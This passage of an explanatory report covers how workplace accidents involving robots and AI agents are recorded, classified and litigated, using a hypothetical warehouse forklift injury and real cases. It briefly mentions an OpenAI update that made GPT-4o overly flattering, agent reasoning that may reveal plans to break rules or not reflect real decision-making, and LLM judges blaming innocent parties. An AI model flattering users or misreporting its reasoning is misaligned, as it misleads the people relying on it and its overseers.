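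In the 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues use an invented accident to show what a recorder might contribute. An elderly woman, Rose, falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot does not raise the alarm. A cleaner's disinfectant has probably damaged the robot's sensors, and Rose has forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet. The black box also recorded that the robot's wireless link to the home's central hub kept failing, which no witness knew. That failure alone would have blocked the alarm. The robot had repeatedly asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem, so the investigators recommend sending such alerts to a maintenance engineer.

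The group has since staged accidents with real robots. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton, a frame that supports the body's movements. Other volunteers acted as investigators, interviewing the injured person and the witnesses and comparing their accounts with the black box data. Exercises like this can reveal whether the procedure is workable, but not how people will behave when a job or a lawsuit depends on the answers.

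### Records for AI agents

When an AI agent directs people, the evidence of what it did consists of the instructions it received, the information it looked up, and the messages it sent. There may be no motor or camera data. Ezell and colleagues argue that an incident report should always identify the exact model and system version and the tools the agent could use, such as a database or a booking system. The developer and the company running the agent should keep more sensitive material, including complete logs, notes on every change to the system, and the state of each tool before and after the incident, and provide it to investigators on request.

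Suppose a chatbot acting as foreman sends a worker to repair a machine that is still live. The worker's phone shows only the instruction. The full log might show that the maintenance database had returned an outdated entry listing the machine as locked out, in which case a better chatbot would have made the same mistake.

Some agents also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can reveal a false assumption or a plan to break a rule, but investigators should read it with caution because, as Ezell and colleagues note, it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

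The obstacles are mostly practical. No secure channel exists for sharing such logs, regulators may lack people who can interpret them, and companies don't know how a court might use the logs they keep. Where no regulation requires cooperation, Ezell and colleagues would rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Companies seem least likely to do so after a serious injury, when a full log could do them the most harm.

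### How Audita grades responsibility

When systems from several companies send each other commands, each company has a motive to dispute the others' logs. Du and Chen designed Audita for teams of robots and AI agents. It is meant to produce a record that all the companies must accept, and then to calculate who was responsible.

Every command is a message that contains its author, its content, the earlier messages it responds to, its intended physical effect, and a digital signature that only the author's secret key can produce. At regular intervals Audita seals the messages under a cryptographic fingerprint. The vendors, the warehouse, the insurer and the regulator can all hold a copy, so they can detect whether anyone has later altered or deleted a message.

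After an accident, investigators define the harm as a condition in the recorded data, such as a person and a machine coming within half a metre of each other. Audita collects the messages that led to it and checks whether each command had its intended effect and whether that effect contributed to the harm. If the routing software ordered full speed but a halt command cancelled the order before the forklift moved, the order did not cause the injury, even if it was reckless.

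Audita then looks for the smallest set of remaining commands whose removal would have prevented the harm. In some cases it has to hold other facts fixed as they actually happened. It checks each answer by replaying the events without those commands, and reports a cause only if the replay confirms it. The grade is:

grade = 1 ÷ (number of commands removed + number of conditions held fixed)

If two planning programs each order a forklift to speed up in the same aisle, and either order alone would have caused the collision, neither order passes the but-for test. The smallest set of orders that must be removed to prevent the collision contains both. Nothing else needs to be held fixed, so each planner's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (2 + 0), or one half.

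The dispatcher that passed on the orders and the forklift that carried them out each get a grade of 1, because removing either would have prevented the collision. Audita marks both as conduits, meaning they only relayed what they received. The four grades add up to 3, not 1, so they are not shares of the blame, and an insurer could not use them directly to divide a bill.

Held-fixed conditions matter when a backup was waiting. Suppose one forklift hits the picker, but if it had stayed in its bay, the dispatcher would have sent another that would have done the same. Removing the first forklift's command prevents the injury only if the second forklift is held where it actually was. That counts as one command and one fixed condition, so the grade is again one half. It seems odd that the program whose forklift broke the picker's leg should get a lower grade because of a machine that never moved.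 None of the accident types in Du and Chen's tests needs a held-fixed condition, so their results don't show whether this is reasonable.

Audita finds a program or person culpable only if they caused harm and broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance, such as a speed limit or an obligation to halt a machine when someone enters its area. Failing to halt a machine can count as a cause, so Audita suits accidents in which nobody locked out a robot.

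### Audita's results and limits

Du and Chen measured error as the total difference between the grades of responsibility a method reported and the true ones. Audita's error was about 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language model asked to read the log and identify what was at fault. The test used teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately inserted faults, and involved no accidents. In 138 of the 145 failures, the program that gave a wrong answer shared responsibility with the one that should have caught it.

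The comparison favours Audita because the true grades come from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, and a method that names one culprit can't score well when responsibility is shared. The comparison also used an older language model, Qwen2.5-72B from 2024, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Another method, which averages each program's contribution over all combinations of programs, came closer at 0.22 and beat Audita when the team consisted of the smallest model.

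The second set of tests simulated accidents in a facility with several robots. In 300 of them, an outside event caused the harm and nobody was responsible. The language-model judges named a culprit in every one of these cases, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE", while Audita never named one. This result is a concern for investigators who use a chatbot to read their logs, although a stronger model might do better.

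Another test used a scenario modeled on the restart accidents in the injury record, in which a worker is struck during maintenance because nobody issued the required halt. Audita found the missing halt in all 74 cases. Unless the list of suspects included whoever had failed to act, the judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, depending on how Du and Chen asked the question.

When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials. The same forgeries did not affect the signed version.

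For safety law, Du and Chen's most important result is that the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases when they changed only the standard of conduct and kept the facts of each incident the same. The causal analysis did not change. The warehouse's routing software might have breached a registered duty to slow down near people, but it would have done as it should if its only duty was to obey the current zone settings. Whoever writes the duties therefore decides much of the outcome in advance, and a warehouse and its vendors would each want to write them.

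Audita also depends on conditions that few workplaces meet. Investigators must be able to replay the software, and on remotely hosted models the exact check becomes a statistical estimate. When Du and Chen tried a reduced version on 184 existing logs that nobody could replay, it did no better than the language-model judges. Influence must also pass through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel, Audita missed part of the responsibility but did not assign that part to anyone else. In the forklift example, the manager probably switched off the zone on a settings screen, and unless doing so produced a signed message, Audita would miss the decision that matters most.

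All the accidents were simulated. Du and Chen based their designs on 42 public records of real robot accidents, but none of those records involves two commands that were each sufficient to cause the harm. They took that case from legal and philosophical writing. In the real accidents with several failures, the failures had to combine to cause the harm, so the ordinary but-for test would have identified each one as a cause.

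Du and Chen prove mathematically that no standard that judges conduct from the record alone can both clear every system that followed its rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm. If the vision model met all its registered duties and still failed to detect the picker, Audita would report that the model was involved but not culpable. An investigator would need outside evidence, such as the warehouse's video, to establish that the output was wrong, and would then have to ask whether the duties were strict enough.

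Audita also applies only to harm that occurs at a particular moment. Du and Chen exclude damage that builds up gradually, so Audita could grade the commands that led to the broken leg, but not the months of quotas that led to a picker's back injury.

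## Classifying the causes

Once investigators have a timeline, how they classify the causes in it largely determines what gets fixed. The warehouse will probably retrain its pickers if investigators attribute the picker's injury to human error, or wait for the vendor's patch if they attribute it to the AI, and either response could leave the slow-down zone off.

### "Human error" and "the AI did it"

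In one seven-year period in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railroad workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains. Railroad managers blamed the workers' errors until the government outlawed coupling by hand. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* takes the example from a book by Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics and astronautics. Some of those workers surely made mistakes, but a job in which ordinary mistakes kill more than 2,000 people a year is badly designed.

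MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides on Leveson's methods, describes human error as a symptom of a system that needs redesigning. It also warns against "root cause seduction", the comfort of believing that an accident has one root cause. An organisation that fixes one cause but not the process that produced it tends to have the same accident again. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 report from CSERIAC, an ergonomics centre at a US Air Force base, treats a mistake as the starting point for an investigation.

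Blaming the AI also leaves out decisions that people made. After the Tempe crash, investigators could accurately have written that Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian. But that would have omitted people's decisions to include a one-second delay, to use only one operator and to deactivate the Volvo's emergency braking.

The label "model failure" also explains little about the software. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Recording the cause as "model failure" would not help anyone decide which change to reverse or which test to add.

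Companies often stop investigating incidents too early, according to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026). It reports that international regulators doubt organisations' ability to learn from incidents and want analyses that uncover underlying causes.

Safety specialists and AI researchers have several schemes for getting past these labels. Each would bring out different facts in the forklift example.

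| Scheme | What an analyst looks for | What it could bring out | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of controls | The strongest practical way to control a hazard | Pickers and forklifts shared an aisle with no barrier | Why the manager switched the zone off |
| HFACS | Human failings at four levels, from the worker to the organisation | Time pressure on the picker, the manager's decision, no second review | What the software did, and the two vendors' part in it |
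| STAMP and CAST | Controllers acting on a wrong picture of the situation | The manager saw the false stops but not the collisions the zone prevented | Who broke a legal duty |
| Sadowski's framework | Features of trained software that change an existing hazard | Whether the training images included kneeling people | Which of those features mattered on the day |
| AI incident taxonomies | The type of harm and the technical failure | A physical injury after a failure to detect a person | The quota, the near-miss log and the manager |

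### The hierarchy of controls

The hierarchy of controls ranks remedies by how little they depend on people behaving perfectly. In order of preference, an employer can eliminate the hazard, isolate people from it, build a safeguard into the equipment, instruct people how to behave, or give them protective gear. The usual American version also includes replacing the hazard with something less dangerous.

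The hierarchy sorts remedies, but working down it also helps an investigator find causes by asking why the employer skipped each stronger step. The warehouse could have eliminated this danger by stopping all forklifts in an aisle whenever someone had to clear a jam there, or isolated the pickers behind a barrier. The slow-down zone was an engineered safeguard, a rule against kneeling would be an instruction, and a bright vest would be protective gear.

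Software makes the ranking harder to apply. Removing a fence takes tools and leaves a visible gap, but a manager can delete a slow-down zone from a settings screen without changing how the aisle looks. A safeguard that anyone with a password can switch off is therefore only a little stronger than an instruction, even though it acts on the machine.

Sadowski applies the top step to the software itself. An employer can eliminate a trained algorithm if fixed rules or a person would do the job as well. Sadowski suspects that some employers use one for its "cool factor" without any gain in productivity or safety.

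### HFACS and whether analysts agree

HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, comes from aviation. Analysts use it to sort causes into four levels, which contain 19 narrower categories: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. After recording that the picker knelt in a traffic aisle, an analyst still has three levels to fill in, and so has to look at the idle-time target, the manager and the company's rules for changing safety settings.

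Analysts can compare accidents this way only if they put the same fact in the same category. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) tested this with 125 people who had similar HFACS training. They sorted 95 causes from real accident reports, five for each category, and repeated the exercise two weeks later. Agreement on the four levels was acceptable, but five of the 19 categories fell below the minimum for reliability. These were two types of unsafe act (skill-based errors and decision errors), inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations and supervisory violations.

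An analyst could plausibly put the warehouse manager's decision in any of those three supervision categories. It counts as a planned inappropriate operation if the manager weighed the risk and accepted it, and as a violation if company rules forbade it. So two competent investigators might classify the most important fact in the case differently.

Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) published the results under the same title and concluded that the scheme was reliable. Participants agreed slightly better with their own earlier answers than with each other. However, they were sorting causes that someone else had already identified, so the study doesn't show whether two analysts sent to the same warehouse would find the same causes.

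Other evidence is mixed. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement, though Wiegmann and Shappell devised HFACS themselves. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, found low agreement in a small military air traffic control organisation, among both controllers and human factors specialists. A warehouse safety officer's position is probably closer to that of Olsen's controllers than to that of people who have just finished a training workshop.

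Cohen and colleagues also found that agreement improved with training and when users kept to the original framework. Anyone who adds categories for AI would therefore need to test the new version.

Ezell and colleagues have designed a scheme for AI agents in the same spirit, with three groups of causes:

- **System factors** are choices in training and design, such as the training data or the code that connects the model to its tools.
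- **Contextual factors** are conditions at the time, such as an ambiguous task, a faulty tool or bad information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

If the vision model did not detect the picker, that was an observation error. If it detected something and classified it as a pallet, that was an error of understanding. If the routing software kept the forklift at full speed despite a correct classification, that was a decision error. Ezell and colleagues stress that these terms describe behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind. Their scheme covers the agent in detail but has no level for supervision, so an investigator would still need HFACS, or something like it, to classify any failures by the manager.

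### STAMP and CAST

Leveson proposed an accident model called STAMP in the early 2000s to go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about every factor in an accident, including social and organisational ones. In STAMP, as *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains, safety emerges from the interactions among people, machines and their environment. An accident can therefore happen without any part breaking.

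Analysts draw the system as layers of controllers, which may be people, companies, regulators or software. Each controller issues commands to the layer below and gets information back. It also works from a process model, its picture of what it controls. A driver's process model might include the belief that the road ahead is clear.

Analysts use CAST to apply STAMP to an accident that has happened. Red Hat, a software company that suggests using CAST to investigate outages, lists five steps: collect the basic facts, map the controllers, analyse each one's part in the loss, find the flaws in the overall structure, and plan improvements. In the third step, analysts record each controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances, and the errors in its process model.

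The MIT slides apply this to Comair flight 5191, which crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The crew took off in the dark from a runway that was too short, because they thought they were on the longer one. Construction had changed the taxi route, and their airport chart was out of date.

The airline had received a fax about the change but did not put it in the crew's flight papers because it trusted the airport's recorded broadcast to pass on such notices. The air traffic controller, who was short of sleep and handling both the tower and the radar, left some of the notices out of the broadcast. The company that made the chart assumed its document software always alerted staff to new data that needed checking. The airport authority had passed its last three inspections and believed compliance meant safety.

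"Pilot error" would have been an accurate description of the take-off, but retraining the pilots would have left all the other mistaken beliefs in place.

CAST suits a warehouse with several vendors because analysts can follow control from one company to another. In the forklift example, the manager could see the time lost to each false stop but had no record of the collisions that the zone had prevented. The vision vendor may not have known that pickers kneel to clear jams. The picker may have assumed that forklifts that kept stopping for nothing would stop for a person. Each of these errors points to missing information, such as near-miss reports that never reached the vendor or an update that nobody announced to the pickers.

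The method works less well on the trained model itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that developers specify through examples instead of written procedures. If a fixed program ignores stationary objects, an analyst can find the rule that makes it do so. With a trained model, the analyst can establish what it classified the picker as, but may find no rule behind the classification and will have to examine the training images and tests. The paper also warns that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed a STAMP analysis.

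CAST is designed not to assign blame, so an OSHA inspector can't learn from a CAST report whether the employer broke the law. Du and Chen intend Audita to supply evidence for both blame-free and legal inquiries.

### Sadowski's framework for AI hazards

HFACS and CAST are general methods that investigators have to adapt to AI. Sadowski built a framework specifically for AI, based on the view that trained software alters existing hazards. Sadowski compares AI to nanotechnology, where safety researchers made progress once they set aside the hype and treated nanomaterials as chemicals, which let them extend their existing methods.

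The framework lists characteristics of AI systems that can make a hazard worse:

- **Data and method design.** The training data may be unrepresentative, or an employer may use a model for a job it was not built for.
- **Workers' trust in the software.** People may trust it too much or too little, especially if it gives no understandable reasons.
- **Trust between workers and management.** Managers may control the software and the data it collects, which can lead to surveillance, or to blaming an operator for a developer's mistake.
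- **Changes in skills and pace.** Workers may need retraining, lose skills, or have to keep up with an algorithm. If they seldom have to take over from the software, they may also have too little to do.
- **Security and malfunction.** Hackers may alter the system, or a sensor may fail.

An employer can assess the result in two ways. Hazard-side assessment measures the danger itself with familiar methods, and works even if nobody on site understands the software. For a self-driving forklift, the employer would inspect incident reports and compensation claims. The warehouse could also have counted near misses per shift before and after the vendor's update without the vendor's help, but two weeks of counts might be too few to reveal a change.

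System-side assessment examines the listed characteristics. An assessor might ask whether the training images resemble the warehouse, or what the pickers expect a forklift to do when it detects them. The answers could reveal a problem before the first near miss, although the employer may need the vendor to provide some of them.

Sadowski divides remedies by who can carry them out. The employer can improve work design by training everyone who works near the forklifts, not only their operators, and by telling workers how managers will use the camera footage. The developer can improve software design by testing on images that the customer helped to choose and by building in understandable explanations of the forklift's behaviour. The slow-down zone falls into both categories, because a software firm allowed it to be switched off and the warehouse's manager switched it off.

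The framework came from an informal review of the literature and conversations with researchers and practitioners. Sadowski offers it as a starting point for research, so it is more useful for knowing what to look for than for estimating how often each problem injures people.

NIOSH has since publicised the framework in *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025), which also summarises five options from a 2024 article by Howard and Schulte: new computing skills for safety staff and others, joint evaluations by developers and safety practitioners, independent audits, certification, and a documented body of evidence that a system is safe to operate. The NIOSH publication summarises two articles and sets no official standard.

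One of the evaluations it describes checks whether a system's results match what its developer intended. The forklift might pass that check, because if the developer intended the routing software to follow the zone settings, driving at full speed through an unprotected aisle was an intended result.

### Taxonomies made for AI incidents

Researchers who study AI failures of all kinds have their own classifications, mainly for sorting entries in incident databases. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), requires four elements for an AI harm: an entity that experienced it, an actual or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour that passes the but-for test.

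Under this test, the Tempe crash was an AI harm. A driverless metro train's 2017 crash into a wall in Delhi was not, because staff had failed to apply the train's brakes after a maintenance check. The picker's broken leg would count if the vision model failed to detect the picker, but not if worn brakes alone caused the collision.

That distinction is useful for counting AI incidents but not for preventing injuries. Investigators in Delhi would still need to know why one forgotten step could send a train into a wall. If the leg injury does count as an AI harm, it is a physical injury under CSET's harm categories, which don't cover the manager's decision.

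CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than tangible ones, and they identified death most consistently. In one disputed case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and people could reasonably disagree about whether this harmed anyone. Analysts are therefore likely to agree much more often about how to classify a broken leg than stress caused by monitoring software.

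CSET applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. Its annotators could answer "maybe" when the link between the AI and the harm was unclear, according to the field definitions on the AI Incident Database's website. The same option would be useful on injury forms.

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes two other taxonomies. Goals, Methods, and Failures records the AI's purpose, the technology it used and how it failed technically. The MIT AI Risk Repository's scheme records the type of risk, whether it arose before or after deployment, whether it was intentional, and whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible. The last field could bring back the choice between "human error" and "the AI did it", because an analyst would have to decide whether the manager or the model was responsible for the broken leg.

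Technical categories can also be too broad. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A classification that includes little context might record both as collisions involving the same kind of technical failure, although the remedies would differ.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the AI Incident Database across 13 categories of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The model's ratings match the expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. But the tracker rates single incidents, so it does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as strain from months of quotas.

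### Tracing incidents back to design

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) try to explain workplace AI incidents by looking at the behaviour that workers want from AI systems. They asked 202 workers and 197 AI developers how an AI system should behave in 171 work tasks. The answers covered 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable.

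They then used the language model GPT-5 to analyse all 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to November 2025. It classified 286 as workplace incidents and matched 214 of those to tasks in the survey. Some incidents involved several tasks, which gave 482 cases. For each case, the model judged whether the AI had shown the opposite of a trait that workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened without that mismatch. If not, the researchers counted the mismatch as a cause.

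In 179 of the 214 incidents (84%), the study found a mismatch between how the AI behaved and how workers wanted it to behave. In 59% of the mismatched cases, the AI was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Mismatches were most common in legal work, at 97% of incidents, often because a tool had invented court cases.

The researchers attributed about three-quarters of the mismatched cases to developers, who tended to favour speed and efficiency. The exact share is unclear because the paper gives 73.6%, but its counts (293 of 378) come to 77.5%.

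To check the model, two researchers reviewed samples of 100 incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two researchers scored 0.79 with each other on which incidents happened at work, and GPT-5 scored 0.85 against their agreed answers. GPT-5 scored 0.97 for matching tasks and 0.90 for identifying traits.

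These scores probably overstate how well the model did. For the first two jobs, the researchers rewrote the instructions after seeing the model's mistakes, then tested it again on the same 100 incidents. For tasks and traits, they judged answers the model had already given, and people are more likely to agree with an answer they are shown than to reach the same one on their own.

A larger problem is that the survey defined the "basic" trait as fast and simple even if less perfect. Almost any AI system that makes a harmful mistake could fit that description, and almost any worker would prefer a precise system. Much of the 84% may therefore reflect only that the systems made mistakes.

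The paper acknowledges that the database is biased towards newsworthy incidents, that the survey covers single tasks rather than whole jobs, and that judging what would have happened otherwise can't prove causation as an experiment could. The attribution to developers is also indirect. The developers surveyed had not built the systems in the incidents, so their answers show what developers in general prefer.

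For workplace safety law, the main limit is that the survey covered only computer-based tasks, which excludes picking and driving forklifts. The study does cover algorithmic management, using the example of Amazon software that dismissed delivery drivers for lateness even when traffic or weather was to blame. But it compared that software with what human resources staff wanted, although the people harmed were the drivers. An investigator using the method in a warehouse should ask the pickers, as well as the managers who use the software, what they need from it.

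### A minimum record

Investigators can prepare for any of these schemes by recording a short set of facts before they choose categories. Ezell and colleagues ask for version and tool details, which describe the software, but an injury investigation also needs facts about the workplace. Nine fields would cover the main points.

| Field | Possible entry for the forklift example |
|---|---|
| The event, or the period of exposure | Forklift hit a kneeling picker; speed and time |
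| Everything that controlled the machine or the task, with versions | Vision model, routing software, task software, manager; each program trained, fixed or unknown |
| Recent changes, and who approved them | Model update two weeks earlier; zone switched off after false stops |
| What each controller's information showed, against what was there | Model output: no person. Manager's reports: false stops only |
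| Safeguards that were missing, off or bypassed | Slow-down zone off; no barrier in the aisle |
| Targets and time pressure | Picker's hourly target; whether clearing a jam counted as idle time |
| Earlier warnings, and who received them | Near-miss log; nobody assigned to read it |
| Tests of each suspected cause | Old and new models run on the same images; braking tested at both speeds |
| The strongest control not in place, and who could provide it | Barrier: warehouse. Tests on kneeling figures: vision vendor |

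For a strain injury, the first entry would be a span of months and the picker's actual work rate over that time. Every field should accept "unknown", with a note of who might have the information.

The record has no field for the main cause because investigators in a hurry would fill it with one of the two labels that end an inquiry too early. It also leaves out the finer categories because Ergai's coders agreed less on those than on the broad levels. Researchers could apply HFACS or CSET's categories later, and a second analyst could check their coding against the recorded facts.

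## Who pays

Investigators look for the causes of an injury so that someone can fix them, but insurers and courts use those causes to decide who pays. In the United States, the rules depend on whether the injured picker claims money from the employer or sues another company.

### The employer's protection from lawsuits

Workers' compensation covers the picker's injury because it arose from the job, even if the picker was careless to kneel in a traffic aisle. In exchange, the picker normally cannot sue the employer, a rule called exclusivity. Compensation does not pay for pain or distress, so the rule can cost a badly injured worker a great deal.

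The exceptions are narrow. In Michigan, an employer is generally immune from lawsuits unless it acted intentionally, according to FindLaw. State law also treats an injury as intentional if the employer knew it was certain to happen and wilfully disregarded that knowledge. A manager who had read the near-miss log would have known a collision was likely, which does not meet that standard.

California has an exception closer to the forklift example. Workers there may sue an employer that knowingly removed a guard from a power press, if the employer knew that this made a serious injury probable. Switching off the slow-down zone looks much like removing a guard, but the exception covers only machines that shape material with a die. In most states, employers that fail to buy the required insurance also lose their protection.

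Other countries have different rules. In Britain, an injured employee can sue the employer for negligence, and the law requires employers to insure against such claims.

A lawsuit by Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, is testing workers' compensation exclusivity in California. In July 2023 he was helping an engineer take apart a FANUC robot at Tesla's Fremont factory. According to his complaint, described by Rohrlich (2025) in *Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million*, the arm suddenly released as the engineer tried to remove a motor, and it knocked Hinterdobler unconscious with a force that came partly from a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds. He accuses Tesla of failing to make the robot safe before the work began, and FANUC of negligent design and poor instructions.

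Hinterdobler seeks $51 million, including $30 million for pain, inconvenience and emotional distress, which workers' compensation would not cover. Manufacturing Dive reported that Tesla asked the court to dismiss the case because of exclusivity. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a ruling. FANUC did not employ Hinterdobler, so it cannot claim exclusivity itself. It could still argue that Tesla caused the accident by moving the robot and failing to secure the arm.

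### Robert Williams and the robot maker's bill

In 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant, went into an automated storage area to look into a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle hit him from behind and crushed him to death. A division of Litton had designed and built the system. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family said the machine lacked even a warning noise, and the jury took two and a half hours to award them $10 million.

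According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), a jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of an implied warranty. The two sides then settled for less than the jury awarded, and Litton admitted nothing.

Litton tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on. If Ford broke those promises, it helped cause the death in any ordinary sense of the word. The Michigan Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for Ford in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1989). The compensation statute had abolished the employer's liability for the injury, and the court would not restore it through an implied promise. Litton could recover only if Ford had expressly agreed to reimburse it.

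That ruling leaves companies free to decide by contract who pays. A forklift software vendor could require the warehouse to reimburse whatever the vendor owes injured workers. The warehouse would then pay for the picker's lawsuit, even though the picker could not have sued the warehouse.

An employer or its insurer may also be entitled to part of what an injured worker wins in a lawsuit, a right called subrogation. WorkCompWriter's *California Employer/Insurer’s Right to Subrogation Does Not Bar Removal of Case* (2019) describes a lawsuit against the maker of a garbage truck in which this right might have applied. Subrogation stops the worker from being paid twice for the same hospital bill, and it lets an employer recover compensation costs for an accident to which its own manager contributed.

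### Intervening and superseding causes

A robot maker can rarely deny that its machine hit the worker, so it usually argues that someone else's conduct came between its own mistake and the injury. Lawyers call such conduct an intervening cause. If the conduct was so unexpected that the maker should not be held liable for the injury, it is a superseding cause, and the maker owes nothing.

The usual test is whether the maker could have foreseen the conduct. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, criticises a Michigan case in which a slingshot maker had to answer for a child's injury although another child had fired the stone. A court that applied the test strictly might have treated the shot as a superseding cause. But a slingshot sold to children has few uses other than shooting things, so the shot was easy to foresee.

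Superseding cause has an unusual effect in workplace cases because the injured worker often cannot sue the person the defendant blames, as a victim could in most other lawsuits. If a software vendor successfully blames the warehouse manager, the picker is left with only workers' compensation, since most states extend exclusivity to co-workers as well as the employer. Some states reach a milder version of this result by letting juries assign part of the fault to the employer, which reduces what the worker can collect from everyone else.

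### Wanda Holbrook and foreseeable misuse

The fullest court record on these questions concerns the death of Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a car parts plant in Michigan. One of its lines made trailer hitches in six enclosed zones. Anyone entering a zone was supposed to first press a button outside its door. This stopped the robots inside and raised walls to keep out robots from the neighbouring zones, which kept running.

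On 7 July 2015 a robot stalled across the lowered wall between two zones. Both sides in the later lawsuit agreed that Holbrook most likely climbed over the wall to deal with it. The zone she climbed into still had power. Its sensors could register a part that had shifted by four millimetres as an empty space, and this appears to have happened. A robot from a third zone swung in with a new part and crushed her head. Within hours, the plant had a new program that stopped the whole line whenever anyone opened a door.

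Her husband William received compensation until April 2016, when Ventra argued that she had been acting outside the scope of her job. He filed a complaint and Ventra settled for $125,000, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd*. Ventra's argument was risky because workers' compensation exclusivity protects an employer only from claims over work injuries. Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers* reported that the safety regulator had already fined Ventra $7,000 over its lockout failure.

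In March 2017, the plaintiff in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* sued six companies connected with the production line. One robot maker left the case in August 2019. Its engineer had inspected the site and found that none of its robots was near the accident, according to Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019). Two FANUC companies left by agreement in June 2021. By that September only two defendants remained, and the court's 2021 opinion dealt with both.

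The first was Flex-N-Gate, a Ventra affiliate that had commissioned the line. William Holbrook accused it of negligence in how the line was programmed, and he had evidence that its staff helped test the equipment. The judge held that the controller's program was a product, or at least part of one, so Michigan's product liability statute replaced the ordinary negligence claim. But both sides agreed that Flex-N-Gate was neither a manufacturer nor a seller, so it could not face a product claim either, and it left the case.

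Plaintiffs usually want software to count as a product because they may then win without proving carelessness. In this case, the companies wanted that classification, since Michigan caps damages in product cases unless the defendant was grossly negligent. American courts have mostly found that software is not a product, and Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) warns that the decision may be an outlier.

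The last defendant was Prodomax, the integrator that designed and built the line. It argued that Holbrook had misused the line in a way it could not have foreseen. The judge said Prodomax had foreseen it, because its own engineering manager testified that the walls were there to stop people from crossing between zones, even when lowered. In the zone she left, the lowered wall stood only 37 inches above a platform. The claims against Prodomax went forward, but no verdict or settlement appears to have been published.

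The judge's reasoning would make it hard for the forklift vendors to call the manager's decision a superseding cause. A vendor that supplies a slow-down zone with an off switch has foreseen that fast forklifts endanger people and that customers will turn the zone off. False stops make customers even more likely to do so. The vendor would have a better argument if the manager had broken into a setting reserved for the vendor's own engineers.

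It would have difficulty using the same reasoning against the picker, because pickers clear jams and some jams are near the floor. In most states a careless picker would collect less, but a few states still bar recovery altogether.

Michigan judges ask what a maker knew, or should have known, when it made the product. That date is easy to find for a robot, but a vendor that releases a new vision model every few months arguably makes the product again each time. Near misses that customers reported between releases would then count against the vendor.

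### Proving that a trained model was defective

William Holbrook could describe a simple safer design, in which the whole line stops when a door opens. Many states require the injured person to show that a feasible alternative like this would have reduced the danger. Federal courts don't accept a later repair as proof that the original was defective, but they may admit it as evidence that a safer version was feasible if the maker denies that one was feasible.

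A trained model is harder to challenge in this way. Every vision model misses some people, so a single miss doesn't prove a defect. The picker's expert would have to propose a better design, such as training on more images of kneeling people or adding a second sensor near the floor, and then show that it would probably have detected this picker. Running the old and new versions on the saved images might settle whether it would have. If nobody kept the images, the expert would have to rely on error rates.

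Suppose that the old version missed 2 in every 100 kneeling people and the updated version misses 5. At most 2 of those 5 misses would have happened anyway, so the update is responsible for at least 3 in 5, or 60%. The general rule is:

share of misses due to the update ≥ 1 − (old miss rate ÷ new miss rate)

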